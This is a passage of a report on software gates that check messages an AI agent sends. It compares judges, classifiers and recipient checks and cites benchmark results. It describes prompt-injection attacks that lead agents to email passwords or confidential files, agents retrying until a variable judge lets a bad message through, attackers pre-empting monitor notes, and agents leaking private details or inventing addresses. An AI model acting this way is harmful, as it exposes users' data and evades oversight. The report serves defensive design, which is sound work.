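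An outside test, AmPermBench, found a miss rate of up to 81%. Its prompts were deliberately ambiguous, as Yan notes, so the two figures describe different conditions. AmPermBench also found that the classifier never reviewed 36.8% of actions. An agent can often make the same change either by running a command or by editing a file directly, for example, and a classifier that reviews only one of these methods will miss changes made by the other.

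Both tests concern coding, so they don't measure how many wrong emails a judge would let through. But a send gate can have the same gap if it checks the email tool but not the browser.

In September 2026 Sharma and colleagues evaluated auto mode on tasks closer to office work, the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. For each task they generated unnecessary tool calls and tested whether each security system would allow them. They weighted each call by its possible harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects another person or someone's money.

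The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. The last row is a list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on how the agent uses them.

| System | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks it would allow | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30% | 74 of 581 | 1.3–2.5% | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 25 of 609 | 5.4% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
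| CaMeL | 9% | 16 of 609 | 32.3% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| List of tool names | 36% | 99 of 609 | — | — |

Auto mode interfered least with legitimate work, but it allowed almost as much unneeded and harmful activity as the list of tool names. Permission Assistant allowed much less harm with the same model. It reads the user's request and one proposed call, then predicts whether the user would permit the call, which is close to what a send gate needs. It did worse when the researchers replaced Sonnet 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, allowing 13% of the unneeded calls, measured by harm, and refusing more of the calls that the tasks required.

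The auto mode figures warrant some caution. The researchers had to put an instruction in the system prompt to make Claude propose a particular call. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, probably because it treated the instruction as what the user wanted. Most of the "unneeded" labels also came from the researchers' own rules, since they could confirm only 27% of the labels with AgentDojo.

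Reports from daily use contain less information about errors. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one engineering team found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. The figure shows how often the classifier intervened, but not how many denials were right or what the classifier missed.

### Judging a message against a written policy

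Auto mode blocks on the same grounds in every company, but one company may let staff email price lists to anyone while another treats them as secret. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to find the relevant written policy before it judges what an agent has done.

1. The judge reads the full record of the agent's work and a short description of each policy in a library. The published library has 30 policies with 358 clauses.
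2. It selects up to five policies that seem to apply, and the software returns their full text.
3. It writes a reason and labels the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe.

In one example, a user tells an agent that a colleague needs access to a test database and asks for help. The agent reads a file of passwords and emails them to a contractor's outside address without checking with the user. RePolicy selects a policy on external messages that requires the user to authorise both the transmission and its recipient, and forbids sending credentials outside without explicit confirmation. The judge labels the behaviour unsafe. Without the policy, a judge might have accepted the email as helpful because the user had asked for help with access.

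The same policy requires confirmation of the final content and recipients of "high-impact" external messages. A company could use a clause like this to hold the draft contract (6) for confirmation, but the judge would still have to decide what counts as high-impact.

Jiang and colleagues tested RePolicy on six collections of agent records using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average of the 19 systems they compared with RePolicy. The last column, calculated from the number of safe and unsafe records, shows the score a judge would get by calling every record unsafe.

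| Test set | RePolicy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Calling everything unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 99.4 | 95.5 | 66.7 |
| R-Judge | 82.2 | 86.3 | 72.2 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 62.8 | 52.0 | 79.1 |
| ASSEBench | 88.1 | 81.1 | 70.6 |
| HINTBench | 97.2 | 96.5 | 90.2 |
| AgentHazard | 99.2 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 88.2 | 84.2 | 79.8 |

RePolicy's average F1 score is only about eight points above that of a judge that flags every message, and on OpenAgentSafety, which includes messaging platforms, it scores lower. Such a judge would be useless at a send gate because it would hold every message, but F1 does not count harmless messages correctly released. The results on RePolicy's validation set are more useful. It judged 89.8% of records correctly, while 3.0% of all records were false alarms and 6.8% were misses.

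RePolicy also judged records after the fact. In the password example, the record showed that the email had already arrived, but a send gate has to decide before delivery. Jiang and colleagues leave live intervention to future work, along with handling policies that conflict or are missing from the library.

### What the judge should be allowed to read

A judge given more information about the task can make a better comparison but is also more likely to read planted text. RePolicy reads everything, including the agent's tool results. Auto mode's classifier does not receive those results. The judge in Parallax, a security system for agents, receives only the type of action and its content.

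*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) arranges four kinds of check in order. Fixed rules come first. The second stage combines patterns for known attacks with a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injections. A language model then examines the cases that the earlier stages leave uncertain, and it can pass them to a person.

With every check switched on, Parallax stopped all 280 attacks in Fokou's tests but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The small classifier caused 14 of these false alarms, including some for sending emails. It had been trained on injected text, not on agents' actions, and it assigned complete confidence to its wrong answers. Asking the user whenever the classifier's confidence was low would therefore not have caught these errors.

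Parallax's default settings therefore skip the classifier for emails, chat messages and five other kinds of action, and send them straight to the language model. With these settings, Parallax blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions and stopped 277 of the 280 attacks. One of the three attacks it missed sent data to a web address that looked plausible. Fokou had added rules after earlier tests exposed gaps, so new attacks might succeed more often. The test also included only 50 legitimate actions, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

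Parallax's language model isn't given the conversation, so text planted there can't influence it. But it also doesn't have the user's request, so it couldn't distinguish the two salary emails to Ben. A judge at a send gate needs at least the user's own request, the full list of recipients and the final message with its attachments. Adding the source documents would let it check facts, but one of them might contain planted text.

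### Labelling tools once instead of judging every message

A model can also label tools in advance. In a system Yan built, a model reads each tool's name, description and input format when the software first finds it, and labels what the tool can do, such as send, delete or spend. Ordinary code then applies the user's rules to those labels, so no model has to judge each message.

Yan compared the labels with those of three human annotators and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the software asked the user about low-confidence labels, the share of covered tools it missed fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

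A missing label affects every message the tool sends. If the model overlooks that a project-management tool also emails its members, a rule against sending will never stop those emails. But a person can check a few dozen labels once and correct them, which nobody can do for thousands of verdicts on individual messages.

Checking matters most for ambiguous tools. Yan had the model label ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. The clear ones always got the same labels, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels across runs. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so the threshold caught few of the mistakes. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

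### Letting the judge only make the outcome stricter

Defenders of fixed rules object that a model's mistake could release a message that a simple check would have stopped. Supporters of a hybrid gate answer by limiting what the model may do. If the three outcomes run from allow through ask to never, then:

**final outcome = the stricter of the rules' outcome and the judge's outcome**

Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and the judge can turn "allow" into "ask" or "ask" into "never", but not the reverse. If the judge fails or its answer is unreadable or uncertain, the gate asks the user. A planted instruction that deceives the judge can then remove only the protection the judge adds. Yan's software follows part of this design by asking the user when a classification fails or is uncertain.

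The drawback is that the judge can never reduce the number of approval requests below what the fixed rules produce. If the rules hold every first email to a stranger, the judge can't release the harmless enquiry to the supplier (7). If fixed rules required human approval for irreversible external actions, as Fokou advises, the judge would make little difference to messages sent outside the organisation and would mainly catch mistakes in mail to colleagues.

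How much that helps depends on how often the judge raises false alarms. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 messages to colleagues, of which 10 are wrong, and the judge catches eight of those but also holds 3% of the 990 correct ones. The user gets about 38 requests, and about 21% of them concern a real mistake. That is well above the 4.2% at which asking about an ordinary reply to a colleague became worthwhile in the earlier comparison. At the 36% false alarm rate of Parallax's strictest setting, the user would get about 364 requests, and only 2.2% would concern a mistake, which is too few to make asking worthwhile.

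### The promise and the public post

A judge could add most on the reply with the delivery date (5). The client asks whether the order will arrive on Friday, and the agent writes, "Yes, it will be with you on Friday." The recipient rule and the reader-set rule would both allow this. A judge could detect that the user never gave a date and have the gate prompt her before sending. If it could also read the production schedule, it could show her that the order is due on Tuesday. A judge restricted like auto mode's classifier would not see the schedule, so it could detect the promise but not that the date is wrong.

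The fixed rules already require approval for the public post (9), so the judge would help by showing the user what to check. Suppose she asks the agent to thank a conference's organisers, and it adds that she is abroad until Friday. The judge could mark that sentence in the approval request as something she did not ask for. If the post contained a password, the judge could block it outright.

Yan had a model judge 18 everyday actions, giving it the user's task and the current request. Seven actions went beyond the task, including a similar post that publicly said the user was travelling. The model referred all seven to the user, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required. This single run on a scripted day shows that the approach can work, but it doesn't measure how often it would.

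### Verdicts that change between runs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can judge the same message differently from one run to the next. Sharma and colleagues ran auto mode three times on identical input, and any two runs agreed on about 95% to 96% of the calls. In one repeat, it allowed 80 calls that it had correctly refused the first time. Fokou likewise warns that four of Parallax's wrong blocks, which came from its language model, might not recur in another run.

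A model could judge replies about the delivery date inconsistently. "It will be with you on Friday" is a promise, but "it should be with you by Friday" could be read as a promise or a forecast. If the gate held one such reply and sent the next, the user would struggle to predict what it would do.

When verdicts vary, an agent can also get a bad message through by retrying. If a judge lets a bad message through one time in 20 and its verdicts are independent, the chance that the message is sent is about 14% after three tries and 40% after ten. The gate can prevent this for identical messages by storing each verdict with a fingerprint of the content and recipients, like the one in UT Austin's approval system. A reworded message gets a new fingerprint, so after a block the gate should ask the user about any further message to the same recipient in that task.

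## Can software tell who will read a message?

Recipient tiers, reader sets and standing rules all depend on the gate correctly identifying who will read a message. The gate has only an address, a channel name or the name of a mailing list, and from this it must work out which people the message will reach and whether they belong to the organisation. If it gets this wrong, any rule it then applies will be unreliable. For example, if it counts the two contractors in the staff channel as employees, it will release the staff-only update (4) even under a well-written rule.

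### Addresses and channels that mislead

| Case | Why the gate may go wrong | Data that would settle it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests in a Slack or Teams channel | An internal-looking channel has outside members | The member list and each member's account type, at the moment of sending | Who will join later and read old messages |
| Channel shared with another company | It looks like any other channel | The channel's sharing status and full member list | Whom the other company will add |
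| Mailing list | One company address delivers to outsiders | The list's members, including those of lists inside it | The members of lists that another organisation runs |
| Contractor with a company address | The domain matches | The type of employment in the staff directory | Whether the directory is correct |
| Subsidiary on another domain | A colleague looks like an outsider | A list of the domains the group owns | Whether the list includes the latest sale or purchase |
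| Forwarding | The gate sees only the first recipient | Forwarding rules, but only inside the organisation | What outside recipients do with the message |
| Reply-all | The thread has gained people | The recipients of earlier messages in the thread | Whether the user wants all of them to read the reply |
| Lookalike or autocompleted address | It resembles the right one | The user's contacts and the staff directory | Which of two real people the user meant |

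Guests, mailing lists and contractors mostly cause software to miss outsiders, because they look like colleagues. Subsidiaries cause false alarms, because software mistakes their employees for outsiders.

Chat services hold most of the data a gate needs, but the gate has to use the right data. A guest can have an account in the company's own directory, so finding his name there doesn't show that he is an employee. The name displayed in the chat window is even weaker evidence. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes attackers who flood an employee with spam and then contact her through Teams from outside the company, posing as the help desk. Messaging apps often permit such outside contact by default. An agent that relied on the displayed name would treat the attacker as a colleague.

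Mailing lists can contain other lists. Suppose "project-leeds" has nine employees and one other entry, "project-leeds-partners", which delivers to four outsiders. A gate that expands only the outer list finds ten company addresses and sends the message. The gate has to keep expanding lists until only individual people's addresses remain.

The timing of the check also matters, because people can join a list while a message waits for approval. If the gate ties approvals to a fingerprint, as UT Austin's system does, the fingerprint should cover the list's members, since the list's name stays the same when someone joins. In chat, even a correct check covers only the people who can read the message when it arrives, and people who join later can often scroll back to it.

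A staff directory can separate contractors from employees, but its entries are only as accurate as what people told the employer. Verizon's report also covers North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under stolen identities. It estimates that they used about 15,000 identities, typically three to five each, which suggests a few thousand workers, though Verizon calls the figure very uncertain. A gate cannot recognise such a worker, because every record lists him as an ordinary employee.

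A message can also go to the right person at a personal email account, which the employer doesn't control and its security policies don't cover. In *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, the ODPA, Guernsey's data protection regulator, traces several breaches to people who used such accounts for work. A gate should therefore treat a colleague's private address as external, even if the user has written to it many times.

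Before an agent replies to all, a simple check can find anyone who joined the thread after the user's last message. If a client copies in his lawyer halfway through a negotiation, for example, the gate can ask the user before the reply goes to everyone. Code can also hold messages to any new address that differs by only a character or two from a known contact's, but this will not help when a company employs two people called Ben and the agent picks the wrong one.

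The sending software can't tell whether other people see a client's mail. His assistant may read it, or a rule at his company may forward it to a shared mailbox. The user usually can't see this either, so asking her to approve the message adds no information about who will read it.

### What counts as a known contact

Products use different tests to decide whether someone is a known contact. The table shows the results of six of these tests for the client who asked about a delivery date (5), a supplier's employee whom the user saved in her address book and last exchanged emails with four years ago, and a stranger who first wrote to her this morning.

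| Test | Client (5) | Dormant address | This morning's stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user saved the address | Known, if she saved it | Known | Unknown |
| The software saves everyone who writes or receives mail | Known | Known | Known |
| The user has written to the address | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Both sides have written | Known | Known | Unknown |
| The message is a reply in the same thread | Known | Unknown, unless the agent revives an old thread | Known |
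| Both sides have written in the past year | Known | Unknown | Unknown |

The client passes every test, assuming the user has saved his address and they write to each other regularly. The tests give different results for riskier recipients. An automatic address book and the same-thread test both treat a stranger as a known contact as soon as he sends one email. That may be acceptable for a fixed reply, but it would let an attacker qualify for anything else the tier permits.

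A recent two-way exchange is the only test in the table that excludes both the dormant address and the stranger, but it also produces false alarms. An accountant who hears from the user every January will fail a one-year test if the user writes a week later than last time, so a 15-month limit would work better for the accountant.

Dormant addresses are risky because somebody else may now read mail sent to them. A supplier may have passed the mailbox to a successor, or let the domain lapse, allowing a stranger to register it. If a message doesn't bounce, that is little evidence that the mailbox exists, because some servers accept mail for any address. *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016), a study of whether published email addresses still worked, first tested each mail server with a long, meaningless mailbox name. If the server accepted it, the researchers assumed that the server did not check addresses.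 Some servers accept everything to hide which accounts exist. Others do so to catch mail with typing errors, so someone may read a message that the agent sent to a mistyped address.

### The wrong person among known contacts

A known contact can still be the wrong recipient. The linguist Steven Abney received many misdirected emails while he worked at AT&T because he was alphabetically the first Steven in the company directory. Carvalho and Cohen tell this story in *Preventing Information Leaks in Email* (2007), which describes a program for detecting such mistakes.

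The researchers tested the program on emails from Enron, an American energy company whose staff mail became public during a fraud investigation. For 20 employees, they took the most recent tenth of each person's sent mail and added one wrong recipient to every message. To imitate an autocomplete mistake, they usually chose someone from the sender's address book whose address began with the same three letters as a real recipient's. The program then had to pick out the wrong recipient.

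| Method | Wrong recipient found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 41% |
| Comparing the text with earlier messages | 56% |
| Text, frequency of contact and who usually appears together | 81% |

A gate that took its list of known contacts from the same automatic address book would have treated every one of these wrong recipients as known, so sorting by recipient gives no protection against this kind of mistake.

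Carvalho and Cohen also looked for real misdirected emails by searching for words such as "sorry" and "mistake". They found two that they could test, and the program failed to identify the wrong recipient of either in 100 attempts. Both people were new to the sender, and the program had trained only on mistakes involving people in the address book. After the researchers included new addresses in a fifth of the training mistakes, the program identified the first wrong recipient in about 90% of attempts and the second in 25%. The second rate was lower because that message had four new addresses among its 44 recipients and the program had nothing to distinguish them. Its success rate on the simulated mistakes fell to 76%.

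Asking about every address new to the user would have held both real emails without any machine learning. Two cases are too few to show which mistake is more common, but a gate needs to protect against both. Every message in Carvalho and Cohen's test contained a mistake, so the 81% doesn't measure how often the program would interrupt someone whose recipients were all correct.

Gmail later offered a warning called "Got the Wrong Bob". It learned which people a user usually emailed together and alerted her if an unexpected person appeared in the group. It could not check an email to one person, since there was no group to compare him with. The meeting time (2) and the salary spreadsheet (3) each go to one colleague, so this method would not catch a wrong recipient for either.

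Organisations still send data to the wrong people. Verizon's May 2026 report lists misdelivery first among the errors behind data breaches, ahead of misconfigured systems and lost items. The report covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Errors of all kinds caused 1,750 confirmed breaches, and 98% of those exposed personal data. Misdelivery accounts for only some of these breaches, and Verizon's category includes paper mail.

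According to Verizon's executive summary, errors made up 8% of breaches in the 2026 edition of its report, down from 12% in 2025 and 25% in 2024. The smaller share doesn't show that people have become more careful, because the report also counted a record number of breaches. In Guernsey, misdirected emails were again the most common type of breach that organisations reported in the second quarter of 2026, according to the regulator's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026*.

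These figures cover only breaches, not the messages that reached the right people, so they can't supply the error rate p in the earlier cost comparison or show whether agents make this mistake more or less often than people do.

### Where the agent got the address

An agent can get an address wrong by inventing it or by copying it from text planted by an attacker, rather than by mistyping it. The gate that screens outgoing messages can check for this if it has a record of where each address came from. The record has to include the user's instructions, or the gate will also hold messages to people the user has just named.

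*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports many false alarms of this kind. It proposes that an agent's provider deposit money to back a promise, such as "this agent emails only people on this list". Software later checks the record of the agent's actions and pays the user if the agent broke the promise. The check happens after delivery, but it compares recipients with an allowlist much as a send gate would.

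In their fuller set-up, the software raised false alarms in 22 of 298 runs that contained no violation. In 15 of the 22, the user had authorised the recipient only in free text, which the allowlist did not include. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address, but the software flagged the email because her address was not in the structured records used to build the list. "Recipient" here also covers payees and other destinations, so not all 15 runs involved messages. Most of the other seven alarms came from rules that the software applied too literally.

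The checks flagged 15 ordinary runs, all in AgentDojo, or about 8% of the 194 ordinary runs there. They also caught 399 of 427 successful attacks, or 93%. In two of the flagged runs, the agent had made a real mistake. In one it sent money to an account called "UNKNOWN_IBAN", and in the other it sent an invitation to dora@example.com, an address it had made up.

A simple improvement would be to search the user's own message for the exact address. That would release the email to the wife and still hold the invitation to Dora. It would not help if the user wrote only "email my wife", and it would treat "don't copy in ben@yourcompany.com" as permission. If the user pasted someone else's email into the request, an address planted there would also pass. Hua and colleagues would prefer agents to record each authorisation as structured data, which software can check without interpreting a sentence.

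Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, go further and track the source of every value the agent puts into a tool call. The user's request and her contact list count as trusted sources, while incoming emails and their attachments do not. Three checks follow:

1. A classifier compares the action with patterns from earlier runs, such as an address that comes from an untrusted email. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
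2. For unclear actions, code checks whether the address has appeared in earlier legitimate runs and comes from a trusted source this time.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request and makes the final decision.

In one set of test tasks, some users ask the agent to email lily.white@gmail.com. In another task, the user asks it only to delete a calendar event, but planted text includes an instruction to email the same address. An allowlist must either include the address and let the planted request through, or exclude it and block the real ones. Agent-Sentry traces the address in the calendar task to retrieved text. The model then blocks the email because the user did not ask for one.

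Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry with CaMeL and with Progent, which relies on written access rules. They tested the systems on their own large benchmark and, in a smaller set of runs, on the tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn.

| System | Ordinary runs allowed, own benchmark | Attacks blocked, own benchmark | Ordinary runs allowed, existing tasks | Attacks blocked, existing tasks |
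|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, rule-based classifier | 89.3% | 95.3% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL | — | — | 31.0% | 99.3% |

Agent-Sentry did best on the benchmark its designers built, where users often give important details, such as an account number, in the request itself. In the existing tasks, users tend to say something like "read payments.txt and pay the bill", so a legitimate account number comes from the same untrusted file as a planted one. Those tasks also provided only 126 ordinary runs, too few to train the classifier well.

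The paper's abstract gives higher figures for the existing tasks, with 95.1% of ordinary runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but the researchers fitted and tested that version on the same runs. When they trained the system only on their own benchmark, it allowed 64.4% of ordinary runs on the existing tasks with the trained classifier and 79.1% with the rule-based one. An organisation that used it for unfamiliar work could expect many false alarms, though a send gate could turn these into approval requests instead of refusals.

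Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. The software checks whether the named source contains the value, which catches some false reports but not all. A convincing forged invoice can also pass, because the attacker's details are where the user told the agent to look.

Checking where an address came from helps establish that the user chose the recipient, but it can't establish who reads the mailbox. If the user tells the agent to write to "project-leeds", the request is genuine, but the four outsiders on the inner list will still receive the message.

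### Testing the tiers on real recipients

An organisation can measure how well its gate identifies recipients before it lets the agent send anything.

1. Draw a random sample of recipients from past messages in each tier, using the tier the gate assigned.
2. Have someone who knows the people, such as a channel's owner or a member of the HR department, record each recipient's correct tier at the time of sending. This person should not see the gate's answer.
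3. Count a miss when the gate would have sent a message that the correct tier requires it to hold. Count a false alarm when it would have held a message that the correct tier allows.
4. Report the two rates separately for every tier.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Tier chosen by the gate | Outcome | Recipients checked | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Allow | 300 | 6 guests or outside contractors | 2% misses |
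| Known contacts | Allow | 300 | 9 dormant addresses | 3% misses |
| New outsiders | Ask | 200 | 50 colleagues at subsidiaries | 25% false alarms |

The error rates need to be weighted by the number of messages. If the agent sends 900 messages a week to single colleagues, 80 to known contacts and 20 to new outsiders, it will produce about 18 misses among colleagues, two or three among known contacts and five false alarms among new outsiders. Most of the errors occur in the tier for colleagues, even though it has the lowest error rate, so the organisation should correct its records of guests and contractors first.

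A small error rate matters more for group messages. If 2% of the people the gate classifies as colleagues are really outsiders, a message to ten of them has an 18% chance of reaching at least one outsider (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

Six errors in a sample of 300 recipients are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 4%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 recipients without an error. Random samples will also contain few nested lists or lookalike addresses, so the tester should add some of each. Those results should be reported separately, because these cases' share of the test won't match their share of real mail. The test can't cover forwarding, because the person who labels the recipients can't see it either.

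## Can software recognise sensitive content and commitments?

After the gate identifies who will read a message, it must check the content. The message may contain information those readers should not see, or commit the user to something she hasn't agreed to. Software can check for both using patterns, sensitivity labels, trained classifiers or language models that apply a written policy.

### Patterns and labels

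A pattern matcher searches a message for strings with a fixed format, such as the 16 digits of a typical payment card. Order numbers can also have 16 digits, so the software applies a test called the Luhn check. It doubles every second digit, starting with the second-to-last and moving left, and subtracts nine from any result above nine. It then adds up all the digits and accepts the number only if the total is a multiple of ten. One random number in ten passes, so the test removes about 90% of these false alarms. US Social Security numbers have no such check, so more harmless numbers match.

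Pattern matching costs almost nothing per message, but it misses anything without a fixed format, such as "Dan earns a third less than Ben."

Pattern matching works best on details such as credit-card and Social Security numbers, which agents already seem to protect best. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents office tasks that involved files with private details. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences.

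Software that reads sensitivity labels doesn't have to interpret the text, but someone has to label the files, and the software misses any sensitive file that is unlabelled or labelled wrongly.

Even correct labels may give only partial protection. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting that stops ChatGPT from reading Outlook emails with chosen labels, which also keeps it from passing them on. The setting does not check labels inside attachments, so it would not block an unlabelled email with a "Confidential" salary spreadsheet attached. Administrators must also add each sublabel separately, so a rule for "Confidential" would not cover a sublabel such as "Confidential – HR".

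The same label has different effects in other services. In Microsoft Teams, OpenAI lets administrators exclude whole teams by label, but this does not block one-to-one, group or meeting chats. For Google Drive, administrators can block entire shared drives but cannot exclude files by label.

### Classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have marked as sensitive or harmless, then scores each new message. It could flag the sentence about Dan's pay if the examples included similar ones. It takes little computing power to run, but somebody has to collect and mark the examples, and it may miss sensitive material unlike anything in them. If its only input is the text, it also gives a message the same score whether the recipient is the HR director or a customer.

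A language model can read the message, the recipients and the policy together. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) tested this on 149 email tasks containing 480 sensitive items. A model checked each draft before the agent could send it, and the agent repaired any draft that failed.

| Set-up | Emails that leaked, ordinary requests | Emails that leaked, probing requests |
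|---|---|---|
| Checker, with repairs by the agent | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | 42 of 149 (28.2%) |
| Local rewriting, then the checker | 6 of 149 (4.0%) | 28 of 149 (18.8%) |

The probing requests were for details such as exact values or raw records. In the first set-up, the checker ran an average of 1.06 times per ordinary task, which suggests only about nine rejections. If so, it missed more leaking drafts than it caught.

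In the second set-up, a small model on the organisation's own computers rewrote every draft before the check. It followed a list of what to keep, what to make more general and what not to add. The share of usable emails also rose, from 85.2% to 92.6%.

In the first set-up, the check used about 2,300 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) per email, or about 4% of the total. Cai and colleagues counted leaks with the same model that did the checking, under a different prompt, so the table omits any leak that the model missed both times.

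### How well models follow privacy norms

Most published tests measure how often a model leaks information while it writes, not how often it notices a leak in a finished message. Much of this work began with two tests from 2024, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PrivacyLens found a sharp gap between how models answer questions about privacy and how they behave as agents. That gap is a reason to have a separate model check the draft, although the results above show that such a checker can miss a lot too.

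Newer tests involve more information and longer tasks. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented people with an average of 147 personal details each. A detail can be necessary for one message and inappropriate for another. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 workplace tasks, usually with four items the recipient needs and four the agent should withhold.

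| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, 8 models | A detail that the model ever revealed in the wrong message, over five attempts | 15–69% of details |
| Fu and colleagues, 9 models | A task in which the agent revealed any sensitive item | 16–51% of tasks |
| Guo and colleagues, 12 agents | A task in which the agent revealed any protected detail | 32.5–94.4% of tasks |

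These rates measure different things, so they don't show that agents are getting worse. Guo and colleagues also kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. In their test, which has the most recent models, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least, while GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the software that ran it. When they repeated each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

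Models often chose the right topic but the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details it needed, but also 14.3% of those it should not have had. A detector that recognised only the topic "finance" could not tell the two kinds of detail apart.

The results by recipient are worrying for a gate that lets an agent message colleagues freely. In tests by Fu et al., GPT-5 leaked in 42% of tasks involving a colleague at the same level and 17% of those involving an outsider. There were only about 25 tasks of each kind, but leaks were generally less common in messages to outsiders across the models tested.

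A low leak rate may also mean that the agent says too little. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate in that test, but it passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed.

People do not always agree about what is sensitive. Human annotators agreed with the labels in *CI-Work* in 82.5% to 95.0% of cases, so some of a detector's measured errors will be reasonable disagreements. Mireshghallah and colleagues avoided most disputes by having GPT-5 judge each detail under three attitudes to privacy and keeping only unanimous answers, so real mail will contain more borderline cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the labels in the published dataset are empty, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

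Training can reduce inappropriate disclosure. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model inappropriately revealed about 26% of details over 48 *CIMemories* tasks before training on privacy decisions, and under 5% afterwards. The paper does not test whether the improvement carries over to a particular company's mail.

### Scans, combinations and recipients

A scanned contract is an image, so a pattern matcher can't search it until other software converts it to text. That software may misread digits, and the Luhn check rejects any card number with one wrong digit. If it misreads 1% of digits, about 15% of 16-digit card numbers will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and the matcher will miss nearly all of these. For scans, the gate should therefore treat near matches as matches. It should also require approval for any attachment it cannot read, such as a password-protected archive.

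Facts can also be harmless separately but revealing together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A public directory shows that the code means a counselling programme at a named clinic. Someone with all three pieces of information knows where and when the user is going for counselling.

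The researchers wrote 288 such cases and gave a model ordinary tasks that did not require the secret. The model stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when it used one of six systems that stored and retrieved past conversations, and in 22.9% when it could see the whole history. The model was small and completed only about a fifth of the tasks, so a stronger one might behave differently.

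A detector has to check the whole message, because the date, the code and the clinic would each seem harmless alone. Even then, it would miss the disclosure if the agent sent the date on Monday and the name of the clinic on Thursday. To catch this, the gate would need a record of what each recipient has already received.

Other information is sensitive only for certain recipients. An example from Fu and colleagues is a walk-away price, the worst price a negotiator would accept, which her own team needs but the other side must not see. A pattern matcher would treat it as an ordinary number. A language model could catch it if the gate supplied the recipient's identity and the fact that the two sides were negotiating. A reader set would stop it only if the figure came from a restricted file rather than the user's own request.

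### Judging a message by earlier steps

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, propose that security software keep its own notes while the agent works. Their system, ShadowMem, runs before each action:

1. A small language model updates the notes with the user's aim, any sensitive material the agent has found and any suspicious instructions.
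2. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the notes and the proposed action and approves or rejects it.
3. If it rejects the action, the software blocks it and shows a person the reason.

In one test, an attacker asks the agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to him. Each request is ordinary office work. The notes record first that the document is marked confidential, then that the contact works for a possible competitor. ShadowMem approves the two searches and blocks the email.

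The table shows the results for attacks built from harmless-looking steps like these. Every version used the same small model.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Trained judge, no notes | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Untrained judge, with notes | 0% | 0% |
| ShadowMem, trained judge and notes | 8.3% | 94.4% |

Without training, the system blocked everything. The notes helped the trained judge stop more attacks and interfere less with ordinary work. But only 18 ordinary tasks were left for this test after training, so 94.4% is 17 of 18, and the true rate could be much lower.

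ShadowMem also stopped every attempt in a separate test of instructions planted in several places the agent would read. It did worse when attackers posed as the user and could see the notes. These attackers succeeded in 25% of cases by explaining away in advance what the notes would record, for instance by calling a confidential file an outdated copy. The software had no record to check such claims against.

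With notes like these, a send gate could still trace a paragraph to a confidential file after the agent has pasted it into a new message. However, Wang and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, not honest mistakes such as attaching the wrong file. ShadowMem also starts each task with empty notes, so it would not connect emails from different tasks.

### Promises, prices, admissions and apologies

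A message can cause trouble without revealing anything private. Each row below shows a sentence that software should recognise easily, one with a similar effect that it may miss, and a harmless one that looks similar.

| Kind | Easy to recognise | Easy to miss | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
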